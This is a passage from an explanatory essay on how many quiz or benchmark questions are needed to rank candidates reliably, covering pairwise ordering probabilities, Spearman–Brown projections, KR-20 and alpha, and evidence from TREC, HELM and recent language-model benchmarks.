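The full quiz is the right reference when the aim is to reproduce its results. Suppose a laboratory publishes a ranking of language models based on 5,000 questions and wants to know where a new model would place without running all 5,000. The subset should then reproduce the published ranking, including any luck in it. An editor using QuizRank, however, wants the picture that best shows the subject and doesn't need to match the ranking from ten particular questions.

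If the aim is to learn about the candidates, a fairer test compares two sets of questions that don't overlap, and the simplest way to get them is to split the existing quiz. Under the model, the expected correlation between separate sets of n and m questions is √(R_n R_m). With the illustrative figures above, six of QuizRank's questions would have a correlation of 0.47 with the other four. This is much lower than 0.9, even though both figures describe the same quizzes, because both sets are short and errors in either one lower the correlation.

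Comparing two halves of a ten-question quiz shows how repeatable a five-question ranking is. Estimating the repeatability of the full quiz requires a projection based on how reliability grows with length.

Writing a second quiz avoids this. If both quizzes have the same length, the expected correlation between them is R_n, or 0.52 for the six-question quiz in the example, so the comparison estimates reliability directly. A second quiz also captures variation that a split misses, such as when one quiz focuses on color and the next on shape. QuizRank would need one more request to the model that writes the questions, plus the answers to the second quiz.

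A new quiz is independent only if its questions differ from the earlier ones, and a model asked twice about a short article will tend to repeat itself. Repeats within a single quiz also distort the deletion test. If a close variant of a deleted question remains in the short quiz, the deletion removes very little, and the ranking looks more stable than it would if the questions covered different features. Ji and Adar discouraged the model from writing similar questions, but they also noted that small variants of a question can help to distinguish understanding from guessing.

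The remaining option is to compare the quiz with an outside standard, such as human ratings or an established test of the same ability. Only this comparison can show that a stable quiz measures the wrong thing. But a low correlation is harder to interpret, because the cause could be too few questions, poor questions, or errors in the standard.

### Split-question experiments at TREC

Researchers who evaluate search engines studied this problem long before anyone quizzed language models. A search engine's performance varies greatly from one query (or "topic") to the next, so a ranking of engines depends on which topics the test includes. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used past TREC results to estimate how often a different set of the same number of topics would lead to a different conclusion about two systems. They measured this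 directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger sets. The error rates were higher than they had expected, and they warned researchers to be careful, especially when using few topics.

A year later, Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), applied the method to something much closer to a quiz. The 2002 TREC question-answering test put 500 factual questions to each system, which had to return one exact answer per question. The procedure had five steps:

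1. Draw two sets of questions of the same size at random, with no question in both.
2. Score every system on each set.
3. For every pair of systems, check whether the two sets disagree about which system is better.
4. Sort the pairs into bins by the difference between their scores, in steps of 0.01, and compute the share of disagreements in each bin.
5. Repeat ten times for every set size from 1 to 250, then fit curves to extend the results to 500 questions.

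The two sets have no questions in common, so overlap cannot raise their agreement. Voorhees acknowledges that the ten repetitions are still partly dependent, because they all draw on the same 500 questions, and that this could bias the estimated rates. The method can only test sets of up to half the available questions, so the results for 500 are extrapolations.

If two systems' scores differed by 0.05, two sets of 500 questions would disagree about which system was better about 8% of the time. The scores had to differ by at least 0.07 to bring that rate below 5%. By that standard, the systems in third to fifth place in Voorhees's list of the ten best groups were equivalent, as were those in sixth to tenth, so the ranking had only four distinguishable levels.

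These figures do not apply directly to a quiz that counts correct answers. The 2002 test's score gave extra credit for putting the most certain answers first, so a few questions near the top of a system's list had a large effect. Voorhees found that differences between human assessors also affected this score more than they affected a plain count.

The experiment shows that the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of assessor. When Voorhees compared the rankings based on three single assessors with the official ranking, 177 pairs of systems changed order. Only four of those pairs differed by 0.05 or more, and none by as much as 0.07. This is another reason not to apply the usual threshold of τ = 0.9, which comes from comparing assessors, when the questions change.

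### Subsets compared with each other

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of comparison in *BenchBrowser*, a study of language-model benchmarks. They built a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for questions relevant to a use described in ordinary words, such as learning about Hinduism. They wanted to know whether the questions it found would rank eight language models in the same order as a benchmark designed for that use. A disagreement could mean that the two sets of questions measure different abilities, or that the tool had found too few questions for a stable ranking.

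To separate these explanations, they computed three average values of τ, each over 50 random trials:

| Comparison | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A subset of the designed benchmark with the whole benchmark | How much agreement a smaller number of questions allows |
| Two subsets of the designed benchmark with each other | How repeatable a ranking of that size is |
| The retrieved questions with an equally large subset of the designed benchmark | Whether the retrieved questions rank the models alike |

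For most uses, two subsets agreed with each other about as closely as a subset agreed with the whole. The agreement between retrieved questions and the designed benchmark was often much lower, and sometimes near zero or negative. On Hinduism, some of the models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test fell almost to the bottom when asked to complete a passage. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in format, scoring and the skill each question requires. Different questions on the same topic can therefore be a poor substitute for a second draw from the same pool.

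Comparing two subsets is a better check than comparing a subset with the whole, but it doesn't remove the overlap completely. Diddee and colleagues drew the two subsets independently from the same benchmark, so some questions could appear in both. Two random sets of n questions out of N share n²/N on average. Under the model, this makes their expected correlation

(σ_c² + σ_e²/N) / (σ_c² + σ_e²/n)

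which is exactly the square of the correlation between a subset and the full quiz. If six of QuizRank's questions have a correlation of 0.9 with all ten, two random sets of six should have a correlation of about 0.81. They would share 3.6 questions on average. With no true differences at all, the correlation would still be 0.6. For a benchmark with thousands of questions the overlap is negligible, and drawing subsets with no questions in common removes it at any size.

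The choice of control also affects Diddee and colleagues' main measure. They subtract the τ for retrieved questions from the τ between a subset and the whole benchmark, and treat a large difference as a sign that the two sets measure different things. But the τ for retrieved questions compares two small samples, so there is error on both sides. Suppose each sample has a reliability of 0.64, the benchmark is very large, and both sets measure exactly the same ability. The expected correlation is then 0.8 between the subset and the whole and 0.64 between the two samples, or about 0.59 and 0.44 as values of τ. The measure would show a divergence of 0.15 when there is none. The τ between two subsets would be a fairer baseline. Sampling error of this kind is still unlikely to explain the negative values, which are too low.

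### Estimating agreement with the true ranking

*Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results* (Urbano and Marrero, 2016) shows how to estimate the expected τ between an observed ranking and the true one from a single set of marks, without a second ranking.

Their method works on pairs. For two candidates, take the difference between their marks on each of the n questions, and let D be the average difference and s its standard deviation. The larger D is compared with s/√n, the less likely it is that the candidate in front is truly worse. In the simplest version of the method, a t distribution turns this ratio into a probability p for each pair, and

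expected τ = 1 − 2 × (average p over all pairs)

Since nobody can observe the true ranking, Urbano and Marrero tested the method on simulated data. They treated the systems' average scores in three TREC search tests as the truth and generated 30,000 artificial tests of 10 to 100 topics that preserved the statistical patterns of the originals. Their estimates of τ were off by about 0.065 on average with 10 topics and 0.035 with 50, and tended to be too high, especially for small tests.

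As a baseline, they also used a common approach: they split the topics in two, measured the agreement at several sizes, and extended a fitted curve to the full number of topics. All of their estimators clearly outperformed this baseline.

This would be useful to add to a quiz report, since it needs only the marks that step 1 of the usual procedure stores. But the simulations used continuous search scores and at least 10 topics. Five right-or-wrong marks give a much less reliable estimate of s. For example, if one picture scores one mark more than another on every question, s is zero and the order is treated as certain.

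### Human ratings and other outside standards

Older work on quizzes that check summaries also tested quiz length against people's judgments. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) introduced QAGS, which answers the same questions from a summary and from its source document, then compares the answers. If they differ, the summary has probably distorted something. *MQAG* (2023) used multiple-choice questions for the same comparison, and varied their number from 1 to 50 to test how it affected the match between the scores and human ratings of news summaries.

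The correlation with the human ratings rose smoothly as the number of questions increased and had not completely leveled off at 50. The paper treats 50 as a reasonable compromise because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of questions. It reports a similar rise in the QAGS experiments and suggests that a smaller but more varied set of questions might work as well.

QuizRank's six questions and *MQAG*'s fifty are not directly comparable because the two tests measure different things. QuizRank's curve had to reach 1 at ten questions. *MQAG*'s curve had no such endpoint, so its continued rise at 50 is evidence that more questions help. *MQAG* also asks different questions about summaries of different articles, so question difficulty does not cancel out as it does in QuizRank.

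Comparing quiz scores with human ratings can also show when length is not the main problem. QAGS had a correlation of about 0.55 with human judgments on one collection of news summaries, nearly twice that of the next best automatic method. On another collection, whose summaries reworded their sources more freely, the correlation was only about 0.2. Adding questions could raise such a low correlation only if the questions measured what the human raters were judging.

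An established test can serve as the reference in place of human raters. *SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about word meanings from dictionaries. A language model defines a word as used in a sentence, and gets a mark if the definition is closer to the intended dictionary sense than to another sense of the same word. The reference was Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences.

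Zubillaga and colleagues ranked 12 models on random samples of 50 to 1,000 English questions, with 100 samples at each size, and computed the correlation (ρ) between each ranking and the Word-in-Context ranking. The correlations quickly rose above 0.9 as the samples grew, but improved little beyond 500 questions. They conclude that 250 questions are enough for interpretable results. These models were fairly easy to separate because their scores on the full English test ranged from 67% to 94%. Ranking models with closer scores would probably take more questions.

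The two tests use different questions, so part-whole overlap cannot explain the agreement. But they share a method, because Zubillaga and colleagues also produced the Word-in-Context ranking by having each model write definitions and comparing them with the same software. A model whose writing style suits the software would score higher on both tests, which may raise the correlation somewhat.

The results in other languages show the effect of a weak reference ranking. On all 1,000 questions, ρ was 0.93 or 0.91 in English, depending on the version of the test, but 0.77 in Spanish and 0.66 in Basque. Most of the models scored between 50% and 57% on the Basque version of Word-in-Context, little better than chance, so their order was close to random. Zubillaga and colleagues attribute much of the lower correlation to this. More SemBench questions would not help in that case, because the errors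 are in the reference ranking.

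## Why close candidates swap places first

Zubillaga and colleagues' 12 models were easy to rank because their scores were far apart. Candidates with close scores need more questions, which is why a shorter quiz usually keeps the broad order while neighbors change places. A short calculation gives the number of extra questions needed.

### The chance of ordering one pair correctly

Suppose candidate A's true score is Δ higher than B's. On a quiz of n questions, the error in each candidate's average has variance σ²/n, where σ is the typical size of the error on one question (σ_e in the first section). The observed difference between their averages is Δ plus the difference between their errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the observed difference has variance 2σ²/n.

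The quiz orders the pair correctly when the observed difference is above zero. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, the probability of this is

P(correct order) = Φ(Δ√n / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It is 50% at z = 0, 84% at z = 1 and 98% at z = 2. This derivation appears in the appendix of *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark that compares machine-learning methods on 108 data tables containing text.

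The gap and the number of questions enter the formula only as Δ√n, so halving the gap has the same effect as dividing the number of questions by four. Solving for n gives

n = 2σ²z²/Δ²

where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of the correct order and 1.64 for a 95% chance.

### An example with true scores of 70% and 60%

Suppose A answers 70% of all possible questions correctly, B answers 60% correctly, and their answers are independent. A right-or-wrong mark with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for A and 0.24 for B. Their sum, 0.45, replaces 2σ² in the formula.

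With ten questions, exact counting shows that the better candidate ranks first about 60% of the time, ties 17% of the time and ranks second 24% of the time. With five questions, QuizRank's most common length, the figures are 50%, 25% and 25%. The formula gives 68% for the correct order with ten questions because it uses a normal distribution, which has no ties. An editor who tossed a coin after each tie would also choose the better candidate 68% of the time.

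Under the normal approximation, an 80% chance of the correct order takes about 32 questions and a 95% chance about 122. Other gaps give very different numbers:

| True score of A | True score of B | Questions for 80% | Questions for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 9 | 32 |
| 70% | 60% | 32 | 122 |
| 70% | 65% | 124 | 474 |
| 70% | 69% | about 3,000 | about 11,500 |

Getting the order right also takes far fewer questions than showing that a difference is statistically significant. Sabr Research's tutorial *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* calculates that a test needs 6,039 questions to detect a gap between 80% and 82% in 80% of cases, assuming independent answers. The formula above needs only about 545 questions to put the same two models in the right order equally often. The test needs eleven times as many because a difference counts as significant only if it is large compared with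 the noise. Many quizzes that put the better model ahead would therefore not show a significant difference.

Ranking many candidates is harder still because there are more pairs to put in order. Forty-two models make 861 pairs, and even if the quiz had a 95% chance of ordering each pair correctly, we would expect about 43 pairs in the wrong order. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about pairs need a correction for the number of comparisons and an analysis that matches the models' answers question by question.

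### When candidates miss the same questions

Independent answers are usually a pessimistic assumption. Two candidates that take the same quiz tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. Questions on which both succeed or both fail do not affect which one is ahead. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, the difference between their marks on one question has variance

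d − Δ²

This again takes the place of 2σ². When A and B are independent, with true scores of 70% and 60%, they differ on 46% of questions, so the variance is 0.46 − 0.01 = 0.45, as before. If their answers rise and fall together, they differ on fewer questions and the quiz can be shorter:

| Questions that only one gets right | Questions for 80% | Questions for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (independent) | 32 | 122 |
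| 30% | 21 | 79 |
| 20% | 14 | 52 |

The lowest possible figure is 10%, which occurs when A correctly answers every question that B does, plus another tenth of the questions. B can then never be ahead, but the two still tie in 35% of ten-question quizzes.

Wang recommends matching answers in this way for every comparison of language models because it reduces noise at no extra cost. In Sabr Research's example, the number of questions needed falls from 6,039 to 4,904 if the models agree on 75% of questions, and to 1,372 if they agree on 93%.

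Shared difficulty probably also explains many of the ties in QuizRank. At GPT-4o's average success rates (66% on genuine pictures and 30% on look-alikes), five independent questions would put the genuine picture ahead 81% of the time, behind 6% and level 12%. In Ji and Adar's comparison, it was ahead in 64% of articles, behind in 7% and level in 29%. This is only a rough check, because the quizzes varied in length and some look-alikes were harder to tell from the genuine picture than others. But if GPT-4o often gets the same question right or wrong with both pictures, we would expect more ties without more losses for the genuine picture.

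The difference between two candidates' scores is noisier when they have different strengths, because it then depends heavily on which questions the quiz happens to contain. *STRABLE* gives each pair its own noise level and shows that the runner-up may not be the model most likely to beat the leader by luck. In its example, the runner-up is 0.05 behind and resembles the leader, while a weaker model is 0.20 behind but has five times as much noise in its difference from the leader. The weaker model is more likely to finish ahead of the leader by luck because its gap is smaller relative to the noise.

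### From one pair to the whole ranking

Kendall's τ is an average over pairs, so the formula for one pair also gives the expected τ for a ranking. A pair that the quiz orders correctly with probability P contributes 2P − 1 on average. With the formula for P, this equals erf(Δ√n/(2σ)), where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ that rises from 0 towards 1. Averaging over all pairs gives

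expected τ with the true ranking = mean of erf(Δ√n/(2σ))

Urbano and Marrero estimate the same quantity from a quiz's own marks.

For two independent quizzes of the same length, each term is squared:

expected τ between two quizzes = mean of erf²(Δ√n/(2σ))

The square arises because two quizzes agree on a pair when both order it correctly or both order it incorrectly, which has probability P² + (1 − P)². Subtracting the probability that they disagree, 2P(1 − P), leaves (2P − 1)².

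Suppose four candidates have true scores of 80%, 60%, 55% and 30%, and each has an error variance of 0.20 per question. The second and third candidates are the closest pair, 5 points apart.

| Questions | First and second in correct order | Second and third in correct order | Expected τ with the true ranking | Expected τ with another quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 98% | 69% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
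| 160 | over 99% | 84% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 640 | over 99% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The closest pair accounts for just under half of the expected errors at ten questions, nine-tenths at 40, and nearly all at 160. By then the other five pairs are already in the right order, so how quickly τ reaches 1 depends on how quickly the quiz separates the second candidate from the third.

*STRABLE* gives the general rule. As n grows, the expected shortfall of τ from 1 becomes proportional to

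(1/√n) exp(−Δ_min² n/(4σ²))

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between any two candidates. Every pair has a term like this, but the terms for larger gaps shrink much faster. A ranking with one nearly tied pair may therefore reach a high τ quickly and then improve very slowly. If two candidates have exactly the same true score, no number of questions can settle their order, and the formula no longer applies.

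These results assume that the questions are an independent random sample and that the errors are independent, equally large for every candidate, and normally distributed. The normal distribution is a poor fit for five right-or-wrong marks, but the fit improves as marks are averaged over more questions. In *STRABLE*, each "question" is a whole dataset, and the mark is how well a method predicts one column of a table from the others. These marks vary continuously, so they suit the normal model better than marks from a multiple-choice quiz do.

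To estimate how close its ranking was to the true one, *STRABLE* compared rankings from non-overlapping sets of datasets. Rankings from two sets of 54 had an average τ of about 0.86. Extending the fitted curve to all 108 datasets gave 0.90 between two benchmarks of that size, and about 0.93 between one such benchmark and the true ranking. The second figure is higher because only one of the two rankings contains error. It is also less certain, and could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95 depending on how many methods are nearly tied.

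### Three tests on real benchmarks

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a broad benchmark that had scored 37 language models on about 65,000 examples. A tenth of the examples gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. With 400 times fewer examples, the models still fell into the same small groups, but their order within a group was unreliable.

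Perlitz and colleagues also redrew the examples 1,000 times to see how often two models swapped places. Models next to each other in the ranking often swapped even with all the examples. For models two places apart, a quarter of the examples was enough to keep the swap rate below 5% on average, and for models further apart, a hundredth or less could be enough.

This is roughly what the formula predicts. If the models' scores were evenly spaced, models nine places apart would have 4.5 times the gap of models two places apart, and would need about a twentieth as many examples. A twentieth of a quarter is close to a hundredth. With even spacing, neighbors would also swap less than 5% of the time on the full benchmark. They swapped more often, probably because some had almost identical scores.

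In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models on 899 difficult questions from 261 fields. They drew random subsets of the questions 1,000 times and compared the order of the top ten models on each subset with their order on the full set. For subsets with half the questions, τ averaged 0.89.

We can test this account by fitting one number to this result: the standard error of the gap between two models on the full benchmark. This illustrative calculation is ours, but it uses the scores Jin and colleagues published. It assumes that the standard error is the same for every pair of models. A value of 1.5 percentage points reproduces the τ of 0.89, and the predictions for the longer subsets follow from it after allowing for the overlap between each subset and the full benchmark.

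| Questions kept | τ among the top ten, reported | τ, calculated | Same leader, reported | Same leader, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 (fitted) | 94% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 98% | over 99% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |

The calculation fits τ very well, although the reported figures come from a preliminary run. The leader lost first place more often than the calculation predicts, possibly because its strengths differed from those of its closest rivals, which would make the gaps between them noisier than average.

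Independent right-or-wrong answers would have produced a standard error of about 2.3 points instead of 1.5. The error was probably smaller because the models tended to miss the same questions and each score was an average over four attempts.

Even with a τ of 0.89, the order of most neighboring models can be unreliable. Jin and colleagues warn that the benchmark cannot resolve gaps below about two points, and seven of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten are smaller than that. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the usual 95% test would require a gap of about three points, so the two-point threshold may be too low. The ninth and tenth models are 0.17 points apart. If that were their true gap, it would take about 190,000 questions to have a 95% chance of ordering them correctly.

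The third test looks at first like a counterexample. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) ranked six models that generate videos from written prompts. Each model made one video for each of 50 prompts. A vision-language model scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten questions for each of up to 16 aspects of quality, such as smooth motion and accurate physics. With only one randomly chosen question per aspect, the ranking by average score matched the full ranking in all 200 draws.

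Inbasekar and colleagues attribute the stable ranking to the wide differences between the models and to averaging, since even one question per aspect left each model with about 800 scores. The averaging is the more convincing explanation. The best and worst models averaged 4.32 and 3.82, but the third and fourth differed by only 0.03. If the errors had been independent between models, the variance they report would have made those two swap places in about a quarter of the draws. The two never swapped, perhaps because each draw used the same questions for every model, so most of the variation canceled out.

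Removing prompts had a much larger effect:

| Prompts kept | Average ρ with the full ranking | Draws with exactly the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.944 | 33% |
| 30 | 0.959 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.972 | 54% |

Ten prompts with every question still gave each model almost 1,600 scores, twice as many as 50 prompts with one question per aspect, but the ranking was far less stable. Part of the difference may come from the method, because this test ranked the models by how often they beat each other instead of by average score. A more important reason is probably that all the scores for one video depend on how well that video turned out. Only a new prompt gives the model another chance to do well or badly, so the n in the formula is closer to the number of prompts than to the number of questions.

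A draw of all 50 prompts is the full set, so it always recovers the exact order. Inbasekar and colleagues also treat this result as evidence that the ranking is stable. At 40 prompts, 54% of draws recovered the exact order. That figure is more informative, although the overlap between each draw and the full set raises it too.

### Why first place can be safe while the middle is not

In the example with four candidates, ten questions gave an 84% chance of ordering the first and second correctly. The second and third needed 160 questions to reach the same figure. The gap at the top was four times as wide, so it needed one-sixteenth as many questions. *STRABLE* derives this ratio for rankings in general. If Δ₁ is the gap between the best candidate and the second best, then

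(questions to secure first place) / (questions to secure the full order) ≈ (Δ_min/Δ₁)²

The ratio cannot exceed 1, because the gap at the top is one of the gaps that the full ranking has to resolve.

Scores often bunch in the middle. If 20 candidates have normally distributed true scores, the expected gap between the best two is 3.7 times the gap between the middle two. Ordering the best two would then take about one-fourteenth as many questions as ordering the middle two. A candidate in the middle also has close rivals on both sides, so a slight change in its score may move it several places.

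Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the variability of rankings*, describe the same pattern in university rankings. Harvard was first in the THE-QS ranking every year from 2005 to 2008, while New York University was 56th, 43rd, 49th and 40th. In their interpretation, noisy rankings tend to be correct at the extremes and unreliable elsewhere.

Jin and colleagues' benchmark fits the pattern. Its leader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was 3.25 points ahead of the second model and kept first place in 94% of draws of half the questions. The models in sixth to tenth place were within 3.64 points of one another.

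But first place is less stable when the runner-up is close. *FlavourBench* (2026) tests language models on 534 cooking tasks. Across repeated draws of about half the tasks, the median rank correlation with the full order was 0.952, and the median overlap between the two top fives was 80%. Yet the model that led on the full set stayed first in only 46.1% of the draws. The correlation was higher than for Jin and colleagues' benchmark, but first place was much less stable.

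HELM also failed to identify its best model reliably, even with all its examples and a stable overall ranking. Perlitz and colleagues conclude that there was no point in discussing which model was on top. This was partly because HELM scores a model by how often it beats the others. When they removed a weaker model from the comparison, the two leading models changed places.

Models with nearly equal scores can swap places anywhere in a ranking. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, shortened five benchmarks by keeping the questions that were about equally hard for models of similar overall ability from different families. The new rankings still correlated with the originals (τ of 0.900 to 0.948), but the order of individual near-tied models depended on which questions remained. They recommend that anyone who reports a lead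 of less than one point also show that it holds when the questions change.

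## How reliability grows with the number of questions

The number of questions needed to separate two candidates depends on the gap between them, which nobody knows before running the quiz. Reliability (R) avoids this problem by describing all the candidates together. It also changes predictably with the number of questions, so the marks from one quiz are enough to estimate the reliability of a longer or shorter one. Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula for this in 1910.

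### The Spearman–Brown formula

If we join k quizzes of equal length and quality into one, every true difference in total marks becomes k times as large, so the variance of the true differences grows by a factor of k². Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of k. Sijtsma (2012), in *Future of Psychometrics*, uses the same two facts to explain that shortening a test makes it less reliable because the true differences shrink faster than the errors.

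If T and E are the variances of the true differences and the errors in the original totals, R is T/(T + E). The longer quiz has a reliability of k²T/(k²T + kE), which simplifies to

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A k below 1 gives the reliability of a shortened quiz. Solving for k gives the extra length needed to reach a target reliability R*:

k = R*(1 − R) / (R(1 − R*))

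In the earlier calculation from QuizRank's published correlation, σ_c²/σ_e², the ratio of true variance to error variance on one question, was about 0.18, and the reliability of ten questions was about 0.65. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 22 questions, 0.9 about 49, and 0.95 about 103.

These projections depend on the accuracy of the ratio behind them. If the correlation between six and ten questions were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the first two figures would be 31 and 70 instead of 22 and 49. If it were 0.92, they would be 15 and 34. If Ji and Adar averaged ρ over articles with four pictures each, the same 0.9 would imply much better quizzes, which would need only about 4 and 8 questions. So 22 and 49 illustrate the method and are not recommended lengths for QuizRank.

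### What a given reliability means for the order

R is also the expected correlation between two separate quizzes of the same length, and Sijtsma treats this as the definition of reliability. The true scores contain no error, so they correlate more strongly with the quiz scores, at √R.

If the scores are normally distributed, the formula τ = (2/π) arcsin(r) turns both correlations into expected rank agreement. Unlike the formula for ρ, it needs no adjustment for a short list of candidates. With the ratio of 0.18, it gives:

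| Questions | Reliability | τ with another quiz of this length | τ with the true ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 15% |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 160 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 6% |

Going from 5 questions to 10 raises reliability by 0.17, while going from 80 to 160 adds sixteen times as many questions and raises it by 0.03. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual on hiring tests, calls this the law of diminishing returns and describes the first few questions as the most valuable. It still advises test writers to include too many questions rather than too few.

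The order of the candidates improves more steadily than the reliability figure suggests. Each doubling of the number of questions in the table removes roughly a quarter of the remaining wrong pairs, even when R barely changes. At a reliability of 0.9, about one pair in ten is still in the wrong order. A quiz would need about 215 questions to reach a τ of 0.9 with the true ranking, and two separate quizzes would need about 435 questions each to reach the same τ with each other.

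### Estimating reliability from one quiz

Running a second quiz is the most direct way to measure R, but there are ways to estimate it from the marks of a single quiz. All of them check whether different questions favor the same candidates. Here are the invented marks for the four photographs of Donatello's David again, with two rows added:

| Photograph | Material | Hat | Expression | Object underfoot | Hair length | Correct |
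|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share correct, p | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | |
| Variance, p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | |

The oldest method splits the quiz into halves, computes the correlation between the candidates' scores on the two halves, and uses the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to project it to the full length. We can leave out the question about the material, which every photograph answers, and split the other four in three ways:

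| Split | Correlation between halves | Projected to four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hat and expression / object and hair | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Hat and hair / expression and object | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Hat and object / expression and hair | −0.30 | −0.86 |

The result depends entirely on how the questions are split. In the third split, both questions that require a view of the face fall in the same half, so Photograph C, a close-up of the face, gets full marks on that half and none on the other.

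KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937, avoids having to choose a split. It compares the variance of the total scores with the sum of the variances of the individual questions:

KR-20 = (n/(n − 1)) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / variance of the totals)

If scores on different questions were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the question variances, and KR-20 would be zero. The more consistently the same candidates do well across questions, the more the totals spread out. In the David example, the question variances add up to 0.9375 and the totals have a variance of 1.1875, so KR-20 is (5/4)(1 − 0.9375/1.1875), or 0.26.

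Cronbach's alpha is the same formula with each question's ordinary variance in place of p(1 − p), so it also works for questions with partial credit. It equals the average of all possible split-half estimates if each estimate is four times the covariance between the halves, divided by the variance of the total scores. For the three splits above, those estimates are 0.84, 0.84 and −0.84, and their average is 0.28, the same as the KR-20 value for those four questions.

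If errors on different questions are independent, alpha cannot exceed the true reliability, except by chance in a particular sample. Sijtsma stresses that this is a theorem, so it applies to every such test. He calls alpha one of the worst estimates of reliability and recommends alternatives, such as Guttman's lambda2, which are lower bounds that are closer to the true reliability.

For a quiz like QuizRank's, the small number of candidate pictures matters more than the choice of formula. With four pictures and five questions, the usual 95% confidence interval around a reliability estimate of 0.26 runs from below zero to about 0.95, so the estimate is too imprecise to use on its own. Pooling articles with quizzes of the same length solves this, by averaging the question variances and the variances of the totals before dividing. If all 89 of QuizRank's articles had ten questions and four pictures,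 a pooled estimate of 0.65 would have an interval of about 0.58 to 0.71. Ji and Adar already have the kind of marks needed for this calculation.

### Why reliability depends on the candidates

If the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores halves, σ_c² falls to a quarter, and the quiz needs four times as many questions to reach the same reliability. In the running example, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 87 questions instead of 22, and a reliability of 0.9 would require about 195 instead of 49.

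This could greatly change what QuizRank's result means. Suppose an article has three genuine pictures, each with a true score of 66%, and a look-alike with a true score of 30%, matching GPT-4o's averages. The 36-point gap alone produces a σ_c² of 0.032. With an error variance of 0.20 per question, the ratio σ_c²/σ_e² is 0.16, close to the 0.18 inferred from the published correlation.

Look-alikes could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent reliability if the test of quiz length included them. A 22-question quiz on these four pictures would have a reliability of 0.78 but could not rank the three genuine ones, because they are equally good. An editor who has already removed the look-alikes should calculate R from the genuine pictures only.

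### Questions that share their errors

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each new question adds an independent error, but the errors in two questions about the same feature aren't independent. In the David example, the questions about expression and hair length have identical columns because both depend on whether the photograph shows the face from the front. Anyone who thinks the quiz gives the face too much weight would count that as one error appearing twice.

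If c is the correlation between the errors on any two questions, the error in the average of n questions has variance (σ_e²/n)(1 + (n − 1)c). This is the error that a smaller number of independent questions would have:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With c = 0.05, ten questions are equivalent to about seven independent ones. The effective number of questions cannot exceed 1/c, which is 20 here, however long the quiz is.

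Alpha and split halves cannot detect an error that all the questions share. If every question in a quiz happens to favor close-ups, the questions agree with each other, and both methods count the agreement as a true difference between the pictures. Deleting questions at random has the same weakness, so the ratio of 0.18 may be too high. If c were 0.05, the ratio of true variance to error variance behind the same published correlation would be only 0.125:

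| Questions | Effective number | Reliability if errors are independent | Reliability if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 22 | 10.7 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 49 | 14.4 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 20 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Both reliability columns are consistent with the same correlation of 0.9 between six and ten questions. Even a small c would make the 22- and 49-question projections far too optimistic, which is another reason to write a second quiz.

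The ceiling applies when every question shares some error with every other. Near-duplicates more often come in small groups. If n questions form groups of m variants, with error correlation c inside each group and none between groups, they are worth n/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent questions. Ten questions in five pairs, with c = 0.5 within each pair, are worth about 6.7 independent questions. This number has no ceiling as long as the writer can keep finding new features to ask about.

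Ji and Adar are partly right that small variants of a question help to distinguish understanding from guessing, because the error on a question has two sources. One is the choice of feature, since a photograph may show the hat but not the feet. The other is luck in answering, such as a correct guess about a hat that the photograph does not show. A variant gives the answerer another chance to guess wrong, but it cannot correct an unlucky choice of feature.

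For example, suppose each part has a variance of 0.10:

| Quiz | Error from choice of feature | Error from luck | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
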